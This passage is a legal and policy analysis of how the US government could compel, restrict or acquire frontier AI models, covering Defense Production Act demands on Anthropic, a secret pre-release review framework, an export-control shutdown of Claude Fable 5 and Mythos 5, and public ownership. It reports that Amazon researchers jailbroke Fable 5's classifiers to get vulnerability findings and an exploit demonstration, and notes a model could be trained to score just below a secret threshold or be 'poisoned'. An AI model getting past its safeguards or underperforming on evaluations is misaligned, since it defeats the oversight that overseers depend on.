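Suppose Anthropic already sells a new version of Claude to businesses, but the engineers who could install it on a classified network are committed to work for a bank for two months. The department places a priority order. Under the statute, that order takes priority over the bank's. Rozenshtein describes this authority as well established, and Anthropic would have little basis for objecting.

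But the order would cover only what the company already offers. Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. A model still in training, or one the developer has decided not to sell, arguably falls under this exception.

A priority order also does not entitle the government to better terms than other customers get. The Act forbids a supplier to charge more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary order, or to attach different conditions to it. Other customers must also follow a usage policy, so under equal treatment the government would have to follow one too.

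Giving the government's order priority may have little practical benefit. Copying a model takes very little time, unlike making a pump, and delays usually come from a shortage of engineers or processors, or from the government's own security approvals. With a hosted model, priority would matter mainly when the servers could not process every request at once.

### Delivering it without the usage policy

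Rozenshtein, writing the day after the threat, thought the department's most likely demand was for Claude with the same weights but without the contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The government would argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. The regulations let a supplier turn away a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment", but the Commerce Department can override that rule. The government could also rely on its allocation power, because Congress let the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate.

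Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it offers no one Claude without restrictions. On that view, the government would be demanding a new product. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe the Act lets the government force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. He disagrees, arguing that if Congress had meant that, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

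Charlie Bullock, another analyst of the Act whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side has a certain win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

The allocation argument is weak. Allocating something means dividing a limited supply among people who want it, as the government did with copper. Canceling a promise not to use Claude for surveillance does not divide anything. The Commerce Department's regulations also reserve allocation for cases in which priority orders cannot secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy, and there was no shortage of Claude. Government lawyers could answer that the supply of *unrestricted* Claude was zero, but that would concede Anthropic's argument that unrestricted Claude is a separate product.

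Anthropic's position has a weakness too. The company had already agreed to a looser usage policy for the department's platforms than for ordinary customers. Restrictions that vary from one buyer to another look more like terms of sale than part of the product.

The government might not have needed to order Anthropic to do anything. The companies that ran the department's platforms had agreed to the usage policy, and Anthropic could not access the copies of Claude on those platforms. If the department ordered one of these companies to run Claude for a prohibited purpose and Anthropic sued for breach of contract, the company could invoke the Act's protection. That protection is known mainly from cases of late delivery, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to this situation. The department would be using Claude as it wished until the court decided.

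### Retraining it to remove refusals

Changing the contract does not stop Claude from refusing a request. To prevent refusals, the department would need a model with different training, and it might order Anthropic to produce one.

The government's best argument comes from the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a "critical technology item". Retraining Claude could count as such a service. An obvious objection is that a retrained model is a new product. Rozenshtein thinks this objection is stronger when the government demands retraining than when it only wants different terms.

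Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, make the technical case for that reply in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. They argue that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces "a fundamentally different system" that may behave unpredictably when it helps choose targets. This is plausible if the government orders Anthropic to remove all of that training. But Anthropic had already adjusted Claude Gov to refuse less often, as they acknowledge, so the government could describe retraining for fewer refusals as a service Anthropic already performs. Anthropic would have to answer that it had chosen which refusals to relax and had never sold a version without the rest.

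The closest precedent comes from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, including by writing custom software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one request because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". With the Defense Production Act, the government could point to a law that Congress wrote to compel companies. Rozenshtein thinks judges might still balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

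Enforcement would also be difficult. A judge can easily check whether 300 pumps have arrived, but would find it much harder to tell whether reluctant engineers have done their best to remove a refusal without damaging the model. The best engineers can also resign. The government later feared a "poisoned" model, and that fear would have had a stronger basis if Anthropic had retrained Claude under threat of prosecution.

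The department might do better to fine-tune a copy it already has. Its license determines whether it may do that, so the legal argument would again be about contract terms.

### The Steel Seizure case and clear authorization

If a court decided that the Act did not cover a demand, the government could rely instead on the president's own constitutional powers. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), known as the Steel Seizure case. In April of that year, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman could act only with authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that he had neither.

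The Defense Production Act was already law then and included a power to requisition property. Truman had not used that power, and the government told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the power expire the next year, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts.

Lower courts rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that presidents are strongest when Congress has authorized what they do, on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent, and weakest when they act against its will. Congress has authorized priority orders for a model already on sale. If ordered to retrain Claude, Anthropic could argue that Congress deliberately chose not to grant that power, since it kept the power to direct orders but gave up the power to take property. The government could answer that Truman seized most of an industry to settle a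 labor dispute, while Hegseth wanted one product from one military supplier.

Anthropic could also cite the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before reading an old or vague law to give the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

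It is uncertain how much the doctrine would help a developer. Congress clearly intended the Act to let presidents give companies orders, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The tariff ruling weakens Kavanaugh's point, because tariffs are partly foreign policy. The doctrine would matter most for forced retraining, where the government would be interpreting a definition of "services" to include a power to redesign a product.

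### Forced retraining and compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. If Anthropic's choice of principles for training Claude is an editorial decision, an order to remove those principles would make the company express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized some of the choices social media companies build into their algorithms as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle goes. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled for AI models.

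The government could answer with *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). In that case, law schools challenged a law that cut federal funding to universities that did not give military recruiters equal access. The schools opposed the military's policy on gay service members. The Court ruled against them unanimously, reasoning that the law regulated what the schools did rather than what they said, and that nobody would think a recruiter's visit expressed the school's opinion. Similarly, an analyst who gets a translation from Claude on a classified network is unlikely to think it expresses Anthropic's opinion.

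The strength of Anthropic's claim would depend on the order. The claim would be strong if the government told the company to train Claude to argue that mass surveillance is justified. It would be weaker if the order only required Claude to sort location records it had previously refused to process, because sorting is closer to a function than to an opinion. An order that only canceled the usage policy would give Anthropic little basis for a claim, since the company would not have to change anything Claude says.

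### Why Hegseth did not use the Act

When Anthropic refused his terms, Hegseth chose the supply chain designation over an order under the Act. His reasons are unclear, but an order would have been risky. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. If the government had lost, other developers would have learned that the threat was weak. The department also needed Claude less by then, because OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27.

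The threat could be useful even without an order. Baker observes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the department's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also agreed to them for classified work. The threat failed even though this left Anthropic isolated.

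The two threats were hard to reconcile, as both Rozenshtein and Amodei argued. An order under the Act would have meant that Claude was so important to national defense that the government had to compel access to it, while the designation meant that Anthropic was so dangerous that the department had to remove Claude from its systems. An army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but a government in that situation would normally secure the supply and test it carefully while it looked for a replacement. Hegseth threatened both measures on the same day, over the same contract term, which supports Judge Rita Lin's later conclusion that the official reasons for the designation looked like a pretext.

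### Computing power in an emergency

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has proposed using the Act to secure computing power in an emergency. This is closer to the Act's original purpose, because processors are more like copper than like Claude. They are scarce, largely interchangeable, and already on sale to anyone who can pay.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down part of the power grid, and the government needs 50,000 processors for two weeks to search the grid's software for flaws. It could place priority orders with several cloud companies, which would delay their other customers. The Act would protect the companies against claims from those customers. Nobody would have to redesign a product or give up a contractual limit on its use.

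The government would still need a model to run. It could use an open-weight model or one it had already licensed, but a licensed model would remain subject to its usage policy. The order could also hurt developers, since they rent much of the same hardware. A developer that lost a large share of its processors for two weeks might have to pause a training run and delay its next release.

An official who wanted to punish a developer could make sure the government took that developer's processors rather than another's. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring cloud companies to spread the loss of capacity among their large customers in proportion to how much each one rents.

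## Controlling when and to whom a model is released

Secretary Pete Hegseth's threats in February 2026 concerned a model his department was already using. A government can also intervene earlier by influencing when a developer releases a model and who can use it. On June 2, President Trump invited developers to show officials their most capable models before release. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models without a license, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide.

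### The executive order of June 2

In May, Trump had rejected an earlier draft that asked developers for 90 days of early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order asks for up to 30 days. Trump canceled the event planned for the earlier draft and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*).

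The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the process.

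A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials early access and help them choose "trusted partners", which get the model before the public. This is meant to let defenders, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get a model that can find them.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that gave officials a finished model on September 1 could give it to partners on October 1 and still be weeks away from selling it to the public.

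The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, White House AI adviser David Sacks got this position adopted because he feared that the biggest developers would manipulate a licensing system to their advantage.

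The sentence gives developers less protection than it seems to. Officials cannot base a licensing rule on this part of the order, but they keep their powers under other laws, as another clause confirms. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a license requirement under export law without violating the order.

### The framework since August

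Officials finished the voluntary framework around their August 1 deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to see it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House shared it only with the participating companies and had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

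*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited access to it.

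The limit on employees could be the most burdensome condition. Developers use unreleased models internally, for example to write code and do research. If Nolan reads the limit correctly, a company that volunteers for review could lose much of that internal use for up to a month.

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Their commitments are less clear. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterward. Some participants, including Anthropic, already had separate arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier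 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

Trump's advisers told the companies that voluntary testing of open-weight models would not start for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This spares open-weight developers a delay, but some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish them.

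There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the tests might reveal which software flaws the NSA already knows about. But those reasons don't apply to the rules on confidentiality, staff access or the choice of partners. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not even learn which companies take part. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the lack of public criteria for trusted partners and the NSA director's role in both setting and applying the standard.

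The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because part of its job is to break into foreign networks and a model that can find unknown flaws is useful for that. The order calls for restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public cannot check those restrictions while the framework is secret.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, seems to be the kind of model the order was written for. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company then gave Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying customers within days, but kept the strongest cyber capabilities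 for trusted testers. It is unclear whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, but if it did, the designation did not prevent a broad release.

### Export licenses and is-informed letters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian products that could also serve military purposes. An export license is the bureau's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Companies can usually check published regulations to see whether they need one.

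With an is-informed letter, the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a license to export something it could previously export without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the bureau has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and public rules have often followed.

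Showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco reads the source code of a controlled program, the regulations treat showing her the code as an export to India, because she could take what she learns home. The rule applies to source code and to "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents or refugees.

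### The launch and the shutdown, June 9 to 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of such a model (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Fable 5's new safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

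Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about the safeguards to the White House. At a House hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself.

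An administration official told Axios that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. It is unclear whether officials asked before or after the launch. Anthropic's statements of June 12 and June 30 do not mention such a request.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

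Americans could still legally use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available. The company objected that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models, since no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks.

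### The partial approvals and the withdrawal

Officials gave different accounts of what would end the restriction. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable could return "as soon as possible". Anthropic could fix its own product but do little to speed up repairs to government networks.

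Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable 5. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of their current risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

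| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Selected cybersecurity partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | US organizations that the government had approved |
| From July 1 | The public | Selected partners |

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurements, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

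DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, linked the withdrawal to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic's published commitments went beyond a repair. They include early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals, but it made the commitments while two of its main products were unavailable.

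### Whether remote use is an export

The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

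Both grounds concern exports, but most Fable 5 customers never receive the model's weights. A lawyer in Toronto who asks it to shorten a contract receives only the shortened contract. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

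Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access, and argues that Congress would not need to grant this power if the bureau already had it. The argument has some force, but lawmakers also write bills to settle doubts about existing law, and courts give little weight to bills that have not passed.

The government could argue that the model's answers are exports. If Fable 5 explains to a user in another country how to break into a particular system, Anthropic has arguably sent that person controlled technology. This is a better theory, but it would justify restrictions on those answers, not the shortened contract. Fable 5's classifiers were also already supposed to impose similar restrictions.

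The case for control is much stronger when someone can get the weights. Installing a copy in a foreign data center is an export in the ordinary sense. If the weights count as controlled technology, giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic access to them in California could be a deemed export. But Lutnick's letter covered "the Mythos or Fable models", and Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

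Each legal ground has a further weakness. The 2018 act explicitly lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing one person that an export needs a license, but only for technologies that several agencies have identified together through a process that includes public comment. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had no interagency review and did not need one. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreigner. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a third country. That would justify a broad rule, but probably not one that kept Anthropic's Canadian employees from their own work.

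### What review a company can obtain

A company that thinks an agency has acted arbitrarily normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the judge examines the agency's reasons and evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from most of that law. A company can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or acted completely outside its legal powers, but courts rarely accept the second claim.

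A company that learns it needs a license can apply to the Commerce Department for one. Commerce's rules also allow the company to appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau. In June, a company making that appeal would have had to ask Kessler, the under secretary, to overrule a letter from his boss.

Anthropic complied with the June order and negotiated instead of suing. In March it had sued the Department of War within days of the formal supply chain designation, but the June order was costing it revenue from the general public, and officials were saying they wanted to end the restriction soon. One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23 and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable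 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legion argued that the directive exceeded the 2018 act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)) and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge may never rule on either argument, and the government can claim the same power the next time it wants to restrict a model.

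### Whether free speech law limits such an order

Companies and researchers have challenged export controls on software as censorship before. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export license to publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

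These cases only partly help a developer. People can read source code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights to learn what its makers think. Selling access to Fable 5 also looks more like providing a service than publishing a program, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech. A judge who treated the June letter as a limit on what the model does would probably uphold it if the government had a serious security reason for it and the letter did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

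The letter's breadth would be a problem even under that test, because it applied to requests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. American users might have a better claim than Anthropic, because they lost a tool for research and writing, and the Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information. The government would answer that the letter did not mention them and that the shutdown resulted from Anthropic's inability to tell its customers apart. Foreigners outside the United States would have little chance, because the Court held in 2020 that they have no First Amendment rights.

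Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation, the argument that later succeeded in its case against the Department of War. The evidence for retaliation is weaker here, although Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Lutnick's letter did not attack Anthropic's opinions, officials were responding to a specific report from another company, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit a release.

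### The security case for speed

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ. Defenders may need months to repair thousands of flaws, and an attacker may need only one of them. If someone finds a way to unlock these capabilities in the public version, the government cannot take back what attackers learn before it acts. A private letter takes effect the same day, whereas ordinary rulemaking takes months and a public notice would tell attackers that the safeguards can fail.

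The evidence behind this letter seems thin. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models and reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. If the result is right, Lutnick was restricting foreigners' access to capabilities they could get from a Chinese company.

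Officials could not have been sure of that on June 12. A small gap in the safeguards might have been the start of a larger one, and Anthropic had acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. There was also no agreed way to rate such findings, though Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first criterion.

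So a pause of a few days was defensible, but the following two weeks are harder to justify, especially for the uses of Fable 5 that had nothing to do with software flaws.

Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. The danger was that someone would get around the safeguards, which an American can do as easily as a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including criminals. The letter worked as a recall only because the company lacked that ability. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If they build them, a similar letter would leave Americans with the model and cut off everyone else, including citizens of allied countries. The shutdown also took Mythos 5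 away from cybersecurity teams that were using it for defense.

### When a voluntary review becomes mandatory

On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and limited the launch "at their request". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the launch with Lutnick that Wednesday, and CAISI was reviewing the models, according to Quartz (2026). None of the models had crossed OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber risk.

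In a statement quoted by The National (2026), OpenAI described its decision as voluntary and as a "short-term step" toward wider release within weeks. Gao reports that officials had to approve access case by case, while OpenAI said more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Under either account, OpenAI made its decision soon after seeing what happened to a competitor that reportedly refused a pause.

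At the House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler answered that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any company thinking of skipping the order's process was now aware of them. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that this amounts to soft compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime".

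Suppose a developer has given officials a model for the full 30 days and wants to launch on Monday. On Friday, the officials ask for two more weeks because one test worries them. The order lets the developer refuse, but Commerce could send a letter that afternoon requiring a license. The restriction would then have no end date, and the developer would have no published standard to meet and very limited access to the courts. Given those terms and the 18 days of sales that Anthropic lost, agreeing to a 14-day delay would be sensible even for a developer whose lawyers expected to win eventually.

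Anthropic's behavior after June 30 suggests that this influence can outlast the letter. The company no longer needed a license to share Mythos 5, but it announced that it would continue to "coordinate with the government" on giving the model to more partners in the United States and abroad.

The threat is less believable when a model poses no special danger, and officials who used it over an ordinary product might lose in court, which would weaken later threats. Lutnick also faced political pushback. S&P Global reported that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about policy being made by private letter, while Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Outsiders can't easily tell how often officials have used the threat since, because these letters are normally private. The public learned of this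 one when Anthropic announced it.

Export rules generally do not cover software and information that anyone can freely obtain, so a letter sent after an American developer has published a model's weights would be too late in law as well as in practice. Officials worried about such a model would have to act before its release. But the voluntary review currently covers only closed models, so developers of open-weight models cannot use it to reassure officials.

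## Public ownership, seizure and compensation

Export law let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick take Fable 5 off the market, but it gave him no authority over what Anthropic would build next. An owner can decide that, at least in principle. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump both called for the public to own part of the leading AI companies. Sanders wants the public to own half of each company, while Trump has not settled on a figure.

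### What the government could acquire

Shares carry a claim on profits and usually some votes. At Anthropic, a government that bought every ordinary share on the stock market would still lose a contested vote, because the co-founders hold a special share and a trust elects most of the board.

With a copy of the weights, the government could run the model on its own computers, retrain it to refuse less, and decide for itself what counts as mass surveillance. But it would have no claim on the company's profits and no right to the next model. Frontier models lose most of their value within months, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, so the government would have to keep acquiring new copies.

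A license is the least the government could acquire from a developer. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic was over two contract terms. A permanent license without those terms, plus the right to retrain the model, would have given the department what it wanted without owning any part of the company.

Data centers provide the means to run or train a model, but not the model itself. Much of the hardware that developers use belongs to cloud companies and landlords, who would have their own claims to compensation. Drawing on several years of technical work at a frontier developer, jhallard estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a new operator who knew how to run a working data center could take it over within weeks.

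### Degrees of ownership

*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had already taken federal stakes in Intel and IBM. In August 2025, the government got almost 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, which came from grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

A "golden share" lets its holder veto certain listed decisions, however little of the company the share represents. The U.S. government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The president can now block plant closures or a move of the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. For an AI developer, the list might include selling the company to a foreign buyer, moving model weights abroad or withdrawing a model from the military. Such a share costs very little, but its holder can only stop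 actions such as a model's release, not order them.

| Form | What the government could do | What it could not do | American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Collect part of any profits and cast some votes | Outvote the other owners | Intel, 2025 |
| Golden share | Veto the decisions on a fixed list | Order the company to do anything | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
| Half the votes | Block anything that needs a majority | Win a vote alone | None at exactly half; about 61% of General Motors, 2009 |
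| Full nationalization | Choose the managers and set policy on uses, customers and releases | Make the staff stay | Conrail, formed from bankrupt railroads, 1976 |

TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026) summarizes a survey by Tyler Cosgrove, who traces the government's past interventions to economic distress or national security. The Sanders plan fits neither category well because its main purposes are to share wealth and give the public a vote.

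### The price of half of Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that they closed 17% higher that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. By December 4, according to Fortune, they stood about 45% above the offer price. If the number of shares has not changed, the rest is arithmetic:

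- First-day close: $83 × 1.17 = about $97 a share
- Shares implied: $1.75 trillion ÷ $97.11 = about 18 billion
- December 4 price: $83 × 1.45 = about $120 a share
- Value of the company: 18 billion × $120.35 = about $2.17 trillion
- Half of it: about $1.08 trillion

Schneier and Nathan Sanders put the federal research budget at $200 billion a year, so half of Anthropic would cost more than five years of that budget.

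Other published figures mostly support this share count. SmartAsset gives a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives nearly $2.2 trillion at $122.14 a share on December 3. Both imply about 18 billion shares. But 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives $1.57 trillion at $118.86 the same day, which implies about 13 billion. The lower count probably leaves out stock options and other rights to shares that the company has not yet issued. A government that wanted half of the company would have to deal with those rights too, so the higher count is the better guide.

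The actual price could be even higher, because buyers of whole companies often pay 20% to 40% above the market price, and Anthropic's other owners might demand a similar premium before giving up control. Timing matters even more, since half the company would have cost about $750 billion at the offer price and over $300 billion more two weeks later.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which usually means the market value on the day of the taking. Courts read "public use" broadly, so an owner can rarely stop a taking that Congress has authorized and can usually dispute only the price.

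No statute clearly authorizes the seizure of an AI company. The nearest may be a section of the Military Selective Service Act that lets the president take possession of a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials," and a model does not easily fit that description. A president who seized a developer without a statute would face the same objection that Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

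**Outright acquisition.** If the government takes title to shares or a data center, it has to pay, whatever its reasons. It may also have to pay if it takes control without title. In 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and ran it for the rest of the war with most of the existing staff. The Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim compensation for lost customer routes as well as for the building and machines. Owners normally get nothing for goodwill because they can carry on the business elsewhere, but the laundry had no other place to operate. A government that took over Anthropic's offices and kept the engineers working would probably owe compensation for the business as a whole, which is worth far more than its office equipment.

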